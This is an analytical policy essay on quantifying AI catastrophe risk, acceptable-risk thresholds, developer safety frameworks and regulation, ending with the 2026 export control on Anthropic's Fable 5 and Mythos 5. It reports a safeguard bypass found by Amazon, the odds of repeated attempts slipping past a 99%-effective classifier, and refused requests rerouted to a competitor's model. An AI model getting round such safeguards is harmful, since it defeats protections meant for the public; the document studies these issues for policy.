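The National Research Council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found that the department's assessment contained mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, needlessly complicated probability models, and far more detail than the data could support. Its most basic objection was that the assessment treated attackers' decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much harm each choice would do. But terrorists adapt their methods and look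 for targets where they are likely to succeed, as the National Academies pointed out with the example of the September 11 attacks.

Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers choose agent A 80% of the time and agent B 20% of the time, and that an attack with A kills 1,000 people and one with B kills 600. The average attack kills 920. The government then buys a vaccine that reduces the deaths from A to 100. If the attackers' probabilities stay fixed, the average falls to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 600 = 200, a reduction of 78%. If the attackers hear about the vaccine and all switch to B, the average is 600, a reduction of 35%. The vaccine may still be worth buying, but in that case a model with fixed probabilities would overestimate the reduction in deaths by more than a factor of two.

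The Department of Homeland Security (2008) accepted most of the conclusions and said its next assessment already dealt with several of them. It was less willing to accept that event trees do not suit bioterrorism. It publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", leaving itself to decide which recommendations qualified.

The criticism applies to AI because a model that makes an attack easier may also persuade more people to attempt it. Righetti allows for this by doubling the share of STEM graduates who try, but the doubling is a guess, and his results depend heavily on that share. In his simulations, raising only the graduates' laboratory success to about 10% leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising only the share who try to one per million leaves it below 33,000. Raising both takes it above 100,000.

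Attackers can also respond to restrictions. When Claude refused requests, one platform passed them on to a competitor's model. An estimate that assumes every blocked user gives up will overstate what a restriction achieves.

### Problems that nobody has solved

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 specialists to list obstacles to better estimates. Three of them, including Murray, had also worked on the cyber model, so the criticism comes from people who want the method to succeed.

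Much of the list is about data. Incident records seldom show what AI contributed. The world without AI, marked 0 in the formula, is also becoming harder to observe. As attackers use AI in more of their work, often unseen by others, analysts will have fewer unaided attacks to compare with and may have to rely on trials with recruited participants. In biology the comparison was difficult from the start, because results vary between settings and depend on tacit skill, as experts told the Federation of American Scientists (2026).

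Analysts also disagree about whether to structure the models as event trees or as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how the probability of each factor depends on others. Two teams that build different structures for the same scenario will struggle to compare their answers. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

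Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Suppose half of would-be attackers are competent and have a 90% chance of passing each of two steps, while the other half have a 10% chance at each. The average chance is 50% at each step, so an analyst who assumes independence gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The true figure is (0.81 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 41%, because most of the people who pass the first step are competent. Correcting for this takes more data, and the number of possible links between inputs grows quickly, from 10 pairs for five inputs to 45 for ten.

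The workshop also left open how many scenarios are enough, how to validate a model, and who should build and update it. An estimate that an event has a 1% chance of happening each year would take too long to check directly, but parts of the estimate can be checked sooner. Examples include whether participants in a trial succeed at laboratory work and how many ransomware attacks appear in police and insurance records, though sources often disagree widely about the damage those attacks cause.

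### Why estimate at all?

If an official calls the risk "low" or "serious" without giving numbers, any decision based on that label still relies on an estimate that nobody can check.

Suppose a safeguard would cost $200 million a year and halve the risk that a model adds, and a government rejects it because it considers the danger remote. If the government values a life at $10 million, it is acting as if the model adds less than $400 million of harm a year, or 40 expected deaths. If an epidemic would kill 2 million people, that implies an added probability of less than 1 in 50,000 a year. Righetti's estimate for his scenario is 450 times as high. The government may have good reasons to think he is wrong, but nobody can ask for them until someone writes down the probability that its decision implies.

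Experts who give numbers can also see where they disagree, as Murray and colleagues argue. If one virologist calls the risk "low" and another calls it "serious", they may agree about the laboratory work and disagree only about how many people would try. Neither virologist is the right person to settle that question.

A calculated figure looks more reliable than the guesses behind it. The extensive mathematics in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment hid some of its errors. A short formula with wide ranges is safer than an elaborate model because a reader with a calculator can find the mistakes.

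### How to report the result

A single figure such as "10,000 deaths a year" leaves out most of what a minister needs. The standard intelligence terms for probability are too coarse for this purpose. On the British probability yardstick, 0.15% and 1.05% a year are both a "remote chance", although the second is seven times the first.

A better report on the bioterrorism scenario would give both probabilities with their ranges: about 0.15% a year without the model (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and about 1% with it (0.15% to 13%). It would state that confidence is low and specify whether the death tolls are means or medians. It would then list the most important assumptions, which are that more people would attempt an attack if they had the model, that nobody adds safeguards, and that one attack in five causes an epidemic.

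The report should give dissenting views, and the reasons for them, beside the main estimate. Here it would say that the outside reviewers' median was 0.6%, not 1%, and that experts are split over whether a suitable virus design exists. Averaging the two camps' views would hide that split. Readers need to see minority views like the Energy Department's doubts about Iraq's aluminium tubes.

The report should also name the findings that would change the estimate, and who could produce them. An intelligence agency might learn that far more people are interested in such an attack than the public record suggests, or a health agency might get a vaccine that stops most of the spread. The easiest finding to obtain is the result of a laboratory trial with a current model. If STEM graduates in the trial gained 2 percentage points instead of 10, and nothing else changed, the estimated annual probability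 of an epidemic would fall from 0.47% to about 0.22%.

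## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Suppose two ministers both accept Righetti's lower estimate, that an AI model raises the chance of a deliberate epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. One would allow the model because it could also speed up research on cancer drugs, while the other would ban it because the people who might die never agreed to the risk. More evidence about viruses would not settle their argument, since they already agree about the facts.

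The size of a risk is a factual question, but whether the risk is worth bearing is a value judgment that depends on whom it could harm, who would benefit, and how much people should give up to avoid a small chance of disaster. A virologist knows far more than a bus driver about how a virus spreads, so he should normally believe her about the danger. But her training didn't teach her how many deaths getting a cancer drug sooner would justify, and his life is at stake as much as hers.

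*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) names three value judgements behind any limit on risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how cautious to be when risk estimates are uncertain.

How cautious to be is a policy decision, though it is easy to mistake for a technical one. An analyst who plays it safe by reporting only the top of Righetti's range, 13% a year, makes that decision for the minister. It is better to report the whole range and let whoever sets the limit choose the safety margin.

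### Limits on industrial risk

Regulators of dangerous industries have been putting numbers on acceptable risk for decades. In Great Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, first published its limits after a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances, traces the current approach to a 1992 document that divided risk into three regions. For a member of the public, the usual boundaries are:

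- Above 1 in 10,000 a year, the risk of death is unacceptable.
- Below 1 in a million a year, it is "broadly acceptable".
- In between, it is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator has to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. If officials value a life at £2 million, for example, a factory may have to spend £4 million or more to prevent one expected death.

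These limits apply to the risk each individual faces, and HSE has another criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers a site's risk intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded this level.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets safety goals for nuclear plants by comparing their risks with those people already face. An average person living near a plant should have a chance of dying in a reactor accident of no more than 0.1% of their chance of dying in all other accidents. The same ratio applies to deaths from cancer. When the NRC adopted these goals in 1986, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the limits came to about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.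 The goals influence which improvements the NRC requires at existing plants, although they are not regulations.

The ratio of 0.1% was a choice. Engineers could say what a given ratio would cost, but not which ratio was right. Before adopting 0.1%, the NRC held two public workshops and four public meetings, asked for comments, and evaluated the goals for two years, according to NRC's *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2001). Many industry commenters wanted 1%.

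Regulators have set very different limits on the risk of accidents that kill 1,000 people. According to a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, British officials considered a chance above 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss officials set the limit for tunnels and fixed installations at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

Copying a risk limit from another industry is risky. A Health and Safety Executive document on nuclear risk, available on the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, warns that people may accept some hazards more readily than others. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that companies misuse risk targets even for ordinary industrial plants.

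### Testing the bioterrorism estimate against these limits

The industrial limits still show why the choice of limit matters. The GovAI summary gives about 10,000 expected deaths a year for Righetti's scenario. In a population of 8.3 billion, that is an annual risk of death of about 1.2 in a million per person. The model also adds 0.5 percentage points (1 in 200) to the annual chance of an epidemic.

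| Test | Limit (a year) | Estimate (a year) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE: unacceptable for an individual | 100 in a million | 1.2 in a million | About 80 times below the limit |
| HSE: broadly acceptable for an individual | 1 in a million | 1.2 in a million | Just above the limit |
| NRC: accidental deaths | About 0.5 in a million | 1.2 in a million | 2.4 times the limit |
| HSE: 50 or more deaths at once | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200 | 25 times the limit |

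By HSE's standard for individuals, the risk is almost too small to bother with. By its standard for large accidents, it is intolerable.

The two tests give different results because the individual test divides the deaths by the number of people at risk. Suppose a factory has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 50 people. If only 50 people live nearby, each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying, twice HSE's upper limit. If 50,000 people live nearby and the same explosion would kill 50 of them at random, each has a 1 in 5 million chance, well inside the "broadly acceptable" band.

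The individual test is far too lenient when the whole world is at risk. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for everyone on Earth would mean about 830,000 expected deaths a year. That is equivalent to an epidemic killing 2 million people about every two and a half years, which hardly any government would tolerate.

The figure of 1.2 in a million correctly uses the world population, because Righetti counts possible attackers and deaths worldwide. Dividing the deaths by the US population would wrongly give about 29 in a million. But the 10,000 deaths are a median, and the mean may be nearer 50,000, or about 6 in a million. That is clearly in HSE's middle band, where a developer would have to show that further safeguards cost too much.

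A country cannot avoid the large-accident test by counting only its own citizens. Britain has less than 1% of the world's people, so an epidemic that killed 2 million worldwide would kill about 17,000 there if the deaths were evenly spread. But Britain would still face the full 1 in 200 chance of that epidemic, because the virus could arrive from anywhere.

The large-accident test is also an imperfect fit, because HSE designed it for one industrial site, while Righetti's estimate covers every lone attacker in the world. If all 1,400 British sites were exactly at the limit, Britain would have an accident with 50 or more deaths every three or four years. In that respect, comparing the estimate with a limit for one site is too harsh.

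The comparison is too mild in another respect, because 2 million deaths are far worse than 50. If the acceptable chance fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for such an epidemic would be 1 in 200 million a year. The Dutch nuclear regulator is stricter and wants an accident with ten times as many deaths to be 100 times less likely.

Righetti estimates the risk at 0.1% a year even without the model, which is five times HSE's limit. A government could not use that limit to decide about one model, because the risk would exceed it either way. It would need a limit on how much risk the model adds.

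HSE requires a factory to pass both kinds of test, and that seems right for AI as well. For an epidemic, the large-accident test should carry more weight, because overwhelmed hospitals and a frightened population are part of the harm, and neither shows up in a risk averaged over 8.3 billion people.

### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds?

AI developers mostly avoid such numbers by setting thresholds for a model's capabilities, not for risk.

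Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds. A risk threshold can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyber attacks and biological weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds may accidentally allow ten times as much risk in one field as in the other. A company that sets a risk threshold in advance also finds it harder to call a risk acceptable once it has a finished model to sell. Risk thresholds also leave the developer free to find the cheapest safeguard that works.

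The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. A developer under pressure could also choose assumptions that bring the estimate below the limit. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each part of the estimate to a different assessor, so that nobody controls the final number. They also recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds to make decisions, and using risk thresholds to help set them, because test scores are much less uncertain than risk estimates.

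Righetti's model shows how this could work. Suppose a government decides that no AI model may add more than 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of an epidemic. If nothing else changes, the model adds about 0.03 points for each additional graduate in every 100 who could make the virus. The limit therefore corresponds to about 3 more graduates in every 100, and the developer would have to add safeguards once a laboratory trial found a gain that large.

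The conversion carries the uncertainty into the capability threshold. The threshold should be a gain of 0.3 in 100 if ten times as many graduates would attempt an attack as Righetti assumes, and about 32 in 100 if a tenth as many would. The trial would also need roughly 420 people in each group, more than five times as many as the Boston trial had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 4%.

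The calculation is still worth doing because the developer has to explain why the threshold is 3 and not 30, and can see which later findings should change it. Koessler and colleagues observe that developers tend to ask whether a capability could lead to a disaster without asking how likely that is. This can make thresholds too strict or too loose.

### How developers' own frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. The researchers, working at SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored every company from 0% to 100% on each. One researcher first scored three of the four groups of criteria, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

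Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could raise their scores substantially by adopting practices that others already use.

All 12 companies did badly on risk tolerance, which means stating how much risk they will accept at most. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the rest scored lower. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's definition starts at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company says how likely such harm would have to be for it to hold a model back. Almost no company described asking outsiders or the public how much risk to accept.

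A definition of severe harm does not limit risk unless it includes a probability. OpenAI's definition is based on the size of a disaster, so any epidemic that killed 10,000 people would meet it, whether the chance was 1 in 200 or 1 in 2 million. Righetti instead applies the definition to expected damage, suggesting that his scenario would meet it because that damage comes to about $100 billion a year.

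The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues graded only what the companies had published, so a company with strict internal rules could score badly and one that ignores its promises could score well. They also checked whether a commitment was present without judging whether it was sensible, so a company that promised to accept no more than a 50% chance of a million deaths could have earned credit for stating a number. They graded Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

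A company can score low on risk tolerance without being careless. Risk estimates are so uncertain that a company could reasonably hesitate to promise that a model will stay below a number it cannot check. But this uncertainty does not excuse the failure to consult anyone, because a company does not need a reliable estimate to ask people how much risk they would accept.

### What the EU and California require

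In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have legal duties under the AI Act and can sign a code of practice to show that they meet them. The code requires a developer to give the EU's AI Office a framework that defines measurable levels of risk for each major danger. These levels are based mainly on what the model can do, though the developer may add risk estimates. The developer must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. As Koessler and colleagues point out, the Act says that a developer's measures should take account of both the severity and the probability of harm. But neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum probability.

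California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models used only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

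California's law uses almost the same number of victims as HSE. But HSE specifies a chance of 1 in 5,000 a year, while California uses the words "foreseeable and material", which a developer and a court could interpret very differently. The law also does not prohibit catastrophic risk above any particular level. California and the EU both require developers to explain how they judge the risk, but let them choose the limit.

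### Benefits, other countries and rivals

Whoever sets the limit has to consider what people lose if a developer holds a model back. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes balancing safety against benefits that people would otherwise forgo, and adds that society may want to control risks that offend its sense of fairness.

Suppose a treatment would save 200,000 lives a year, and a model would make it available one month sooner. Banning the model would then result in about 17,000 deaths, more than the 10,000 expected deaths that a one-year ban would prevent. A limit that ignored the treatment would do more harm than good. But if approved laboratories could develop the treatment with a restricted version of the model, releasing the model publicly would add the danger without that benefit.

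Benefits are also hard to estimate. Maritime regulators have adopted aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths, using companies' revenue to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues warn that this measure would undervalue AI, because much of the benefit of a scientific discovery never appears in a company's revenue. Benefits can also be overestimated, because the developer usually knows the most about them and has a reason to exaggerate.

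The people who benefit from an AI model are often not the people at risk. An American developer's customers pay for its model, but a virus made with the model's help would spread to other countries. Only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so if the deaths were evenly spread, a US government that counted only Americans would count about 400 of the 10,000 expected deaths a year. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti uses, it would value the harm at $3.5 billion instead of $87.5 billion, and might reject a safeguard that cost $10 billion. Countries with fewer hospital beds could suffer more than their share of the deaths, and their citizens cannot vote in American elections.

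Foreigners can benefit from the model too, and there is no world government to weigh their interests. A national regulator could still count every death equally, wherever it happens. Koessler and colleagues suggest that limits for AI may need to cover harm anywhere in the world, unlike the NRC's goals, which cover people near a nuclear plant.

Developers and governments often argue that restraint only lets rivals lead. This is a reasonable argument, because if a less careful company or a hostile state will soon have an equally capable model, holding back may give up the benefits and prevent little of the harm. How much harm it prevents depends on how soon the rival will catch up. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model after four months, a developer that waits a year still prevents a third of the added risk for that year, or about 3,300 expected deaths in Righetti's scenario. Evidence,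 rather than the developer's word, should settle how far behind the rival is.

The argument can also justify recklessness by every company at once, since each can claim that its own model adds almost no risk when competitors will release one anyway. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both allowed the company to judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do.

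Even a limit on added risk fails if each model is compared only with the one before it. If the limit is 0.1 percentage points and ten models in a row each add 0.09 points, all ten pass, but the total risk rises by 0.9 points. A regulator could prevent this by measuring every model against the risk level on one fixed date, or by setting a single limit for all developers together. US officials did something similar for rocket launches when they replaced separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit for all three. Dividing a combined limit among competing AI companies would be harder, since each would want the largest share.

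### Who should set the limit?

At present, AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They know their models best, can act within hours, and see benefits that officials may overlook. A disaster could ruin them, which gives them a reason to be careful, but a company can lose no more than it is worth. At $8.75 million per life, an epidemic that killed 2 million people would cost $17.5 trillion. A 0.5% annual chance of one is therefore an expected loss to the world of $87.5 billion a year, but a company worth $500 billion would bear at most $2.5 billion of that. So even an honest and well-informed company has reason to accept more risk than the public would.

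This is why Koessler and colleagues consider regulators better placed than companies to set the limit. A regulator does not profit from a release, can apply one standard to every developer, and can keep specialist staff to check the estimates. The NRC resisted when many in the nuclear industry asked for a limit ten times looser. But regulators can grow too close to the companies they supervise. They can also be too cautious, because the public is much more likely to blame them for an epidemic that follows a release than for a cancer drug that arrives a year late. Most regulators are also unelected, so a legislature has to give them the authority to trade one group's safety for another's benefit.

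Legislators have the strongest claim to make that trade, because voters can remove them. They can also weigh AI safety against hospitals, defence and other public spending. But they work slowly and seldom have time to understand a risk estimate. SB 53 illustrates both this strength and this weakness. California's legislature decided how many victims make a catastrophe, which no company had the authority to decide for the public, but it avoided the harder question of what likelihood of catastrophe is acceptable.

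Expert bodies could help with that question. A committee of risk analysts would have noticed that HSE's two tests give opposite answers for a global epidemic. It could also explain to legislators what each possible limit would prevent and what it would require giving up, without preferring any of them. If the committee chose the limit itself, the choice would depend on its members' own attitudes to risk. Scientists who build or depend on AI models may value the benefits more than most people do, and those who have spent their careers studying epidemics may be unusually afraid of them.

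The public bears the risk, which is a reason to ask people directly how much they would accept. A survey can reach thousands of people cheaply, including people in other countries. But few people have a settled opinion on whether a risk of 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000 is too high, and small changes in wording could change their answers. Even some of the specialists and forecasters in Righetti's survey appear to have misread a question. Open consultations attract people who already have an interest. HSE received just over 150 responses when it consulted on the approach described in its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, and many were joint replies from interested parties.

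A citizens' assembly avoids some of these problems. The organisers choose perhaps 100 people at random, adjust the mix to resemble the population, and pay for several weekends of evidence and discussion. Ireland used one to consider abortion before its 2018 referendum. The members have time to learn what 1 in 5,000 means and to hear from a virologist and a cancer patient. But the organisers have a lot of influence because they choose the witnesses and the questions. Nobody can vote the members out, either. An assembly cannot meet for every new model, but it could recommend how much added risk is too much for a few kinds of disaster. The legislature could then adopt, change or reject those limits in public.

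## Choosing a restriction and lifting it

A government or developer that decides a model adds too much risk must then choose a response. Withholding the model from everyone is the most restrictive option, and a less restrictive one may be enough.

| Restriction | What it stops | What it costs | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring accounts | Misuse that lasts long enough for someone to notice | Customers' privacy and reviewers' time | Yes, at once |
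| Safeguards on certain topics | Attackers who cannot find a jailbreak | Refusals of legitimate requests | Yes, by adjusting or removing a filter |
| Identity checks | Anonymous attackers and some banned users who come back | Privacy, and access for people without the right papers | Yes, though the developer still holds the data it collected |
| Release to vetted users first | Attackers who are not on the list, unless an approved user leaks access | Everyone else's benefits, including those of smaller defenders | Easy to widen, harder to narrow once users depend on the model |
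| Export control | Use by foreigners, at home as well as abroad | Foreign customers and staff, and trust in the supplier | Yes, by government letter, though customers may not return |
| Withholding the model | All outside use, unless somebody steals the model | All the benefits of release | Yes, but nobody gets back the lost time |

Even the lighter measures have drawbacks. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it insisted on keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this carried "real costs" with customers. The model's safeguards also included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably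 harmless. This makes it harder for an attacker to disguise a request, but it may also block a programmer's request for help checking her own code.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can tighten any of these restrictions after release. It loses that option if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can then copy the weights and remove the safeguards, and no one can recall the copies. Publishing weights therefore calls for stronger evidence of safety than offering the same model as a hosted service.

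### The export control on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of approved organisations could use it, for defence. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The company's side said only that the government had known of the release and not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

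Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called. On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to act. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says they asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and had received no details. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

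At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any "foreign person" anywhere could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no effective way to verify its users' nationality, as Fortune (2026) reports, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

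On 26 June a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes these partners as major American companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, but the government knew who would be using it.

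Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the New York Times report in Deccan Herald, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, his letter said Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future models, and report malicious activity.

Anthropic had also added a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. If 1% of attempts got through, independently of one another, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and monitoring should detect anyone who tries 100 times. The classifier also flags more of ordinary users' harmless requests during routine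 programming.

### What is known about the evidence

Most of the published test results come from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting its models back. The company says that weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. The statement of 12 June mentioned only minor, already known flaws and left out the exploit code.

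Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, backed Anthropic after reading Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. However, Anthropic had sent her the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, but if she was right, the others were relying on secondhand accounts.

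The government's testing centre, then called CAISI, also examined the safeguards before and after Anthropic added the classifier. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". The centre does not appear to have published its own account. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. It is unclear whether CAISI had assessed Amazon's finding before the first letter went out.

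Other parts of the government's case were inferences. In its first letter, the government cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by Business Standard as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The government seems to have named a kind of danger in the letter without giving facts to show it was real.

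Officials may have had another reason that they never made public. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites an unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He could not establish which group it was or how the White House came to suspect it. Anthropic says that officials did not raise this in their talks about the bypass and the export controls. If the suspicion was correct, the group's access would be a much better reason for an export control than the bypass was.

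The two sides were also judging different things. Anthropic was looking at the help this one bypass had produced, while officials seem to have been thinking about what the model could do if somebody unlocked the rest of its capabilities. One official told Axios that no other model on the market passed the bar set by Mythos. The officials' worry was reasonable, since Amazon had reported a way past the safeguards within two days of the launch. But nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous help. Anthropic says its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch.

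### Five questions about the episode

Readers can judge a restriction like this one by asking whether officials showed their evidence, whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere, whether the measure fitted the threat, who bore the burden, and whether anybody stated the conditions for lifting it.

Officials showed very little evidence. Anthropic says it at first received only a verbal account, and the public never saw Amazon's report. There was good reason not to publish the report immediately, because it described a way past the safeguards. But officials could have let a few independent experts read it, and Anthropic managed to find one. Secrecy also made it hard to rule out a worse motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to accept some military uses of its models. Sacks denies any connection.

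Attackers could probably have got the same help elsewhere, if Anthropic's tests are accurate. Fortune reports that officials maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, but they do not seem to have published a comparison with other models. It is less clear whether any rival could match Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the executive director of a Georgetown University research centre says the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to be "capable of similar things". GPT-5.5 had done as well as the first Mythos Preview on the UK's 32-step test, although Mythos 5 was newer than either.

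The directive fitted the threat badly. A bypass works for anyone who knows it, whatever their nationality, but the directive would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while shutting out a Canadian hospital. Anthropic's own rules already barred Chinese intelligence officers, and any who had evaded those rules could presumably have claimed to be American. Attackers lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not apply the directive as written and switched the models off for everyone.

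The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the fear of foreign military use had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but it knows of no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that fear (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Mondaq, 2026). It also points out that the Commerce Department had told companies in three published opinions that using software remotely, without receiving the technology itself, is not an export.

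The government may not have had a better tool than export controls. If Sacks's account is right, officials first asked for a repair or a voluntary withdrawal, and either would have suited the problem. According to IAPP, a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The administration's executive order, issued ten days earlier, had explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A legal power to order a short pause would have let officials stop Fable 5 without treating its users' nationality as the problem. Anthropic says it supports such a power if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

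The export rules still don't provide one. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put new controls on advanced chips, including chips for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the same rule removed an existing control on model weights, which the department had never enforced. The chip controls make it harder for a rival to train a powerful model, but do little to stop a foreigner from using a finished American one over the internet. An official who wanted to stop that would probably have to write another letter.

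The shutdown mostly hurt people who had nothing to do with the bypass. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks, and companies that had built it into their software had to find a replacement. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, quotes a British MP who said that hospitals and researchers in his country had been using it. A customer with employees in Canada sued the government. OpenAI's models stayed on sale throughout. French and British politicians concluded that their countries depended too heavily on technology that a foreign government could switch off. That harm may last much longer than the shutdown. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that developers might also become less open with the government about their models.

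The first letter imposed the control "until further notice" and gave no condition for lifting it, although Anthropic could apply for licences in the meantime. A day later Sacks gave an informal condition, saying the government wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the bypass, Tom's Hardware reports. In the end the company also had to make promises about future models, and the Commerce Department kept the right to change its decision if Anthropic broke them or circumstances changed.

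Still, 18 days is quick for a government, and officials were willing to relax the control in stages. They could have made the control more predictable by stating in the first letter which test the repaired model had to pass, who would run that test, and when the control would expire unless renewed. Mayer Brown suggests publishing the technical level at which a model becomes a concern, so that every developer faces the same rule.

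On the public evidence, pausing Fable 5 for a few days while officials repeated Anthropic's comparisons would have been defensible, but a worldwide ban based on nationality was not. Evidence of Chinese access to Mythos could change that judgement, at least for Mythos 5, but officials would have to show it to someone independent.

### Limits that developers chose themselves

Anthropic had already tried a narrower restriction in April 2026. It considered the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so it gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair software flaws. It called this arrangement Project Glasswing. News Anyway (2026) describes the aim as giving defenders time before such abilities spread.

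OpenAI restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's functions rather than the whole model. In September 2026 it said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, and the version it released more widely refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to loosen these limits for more users through its Daybreak programme.

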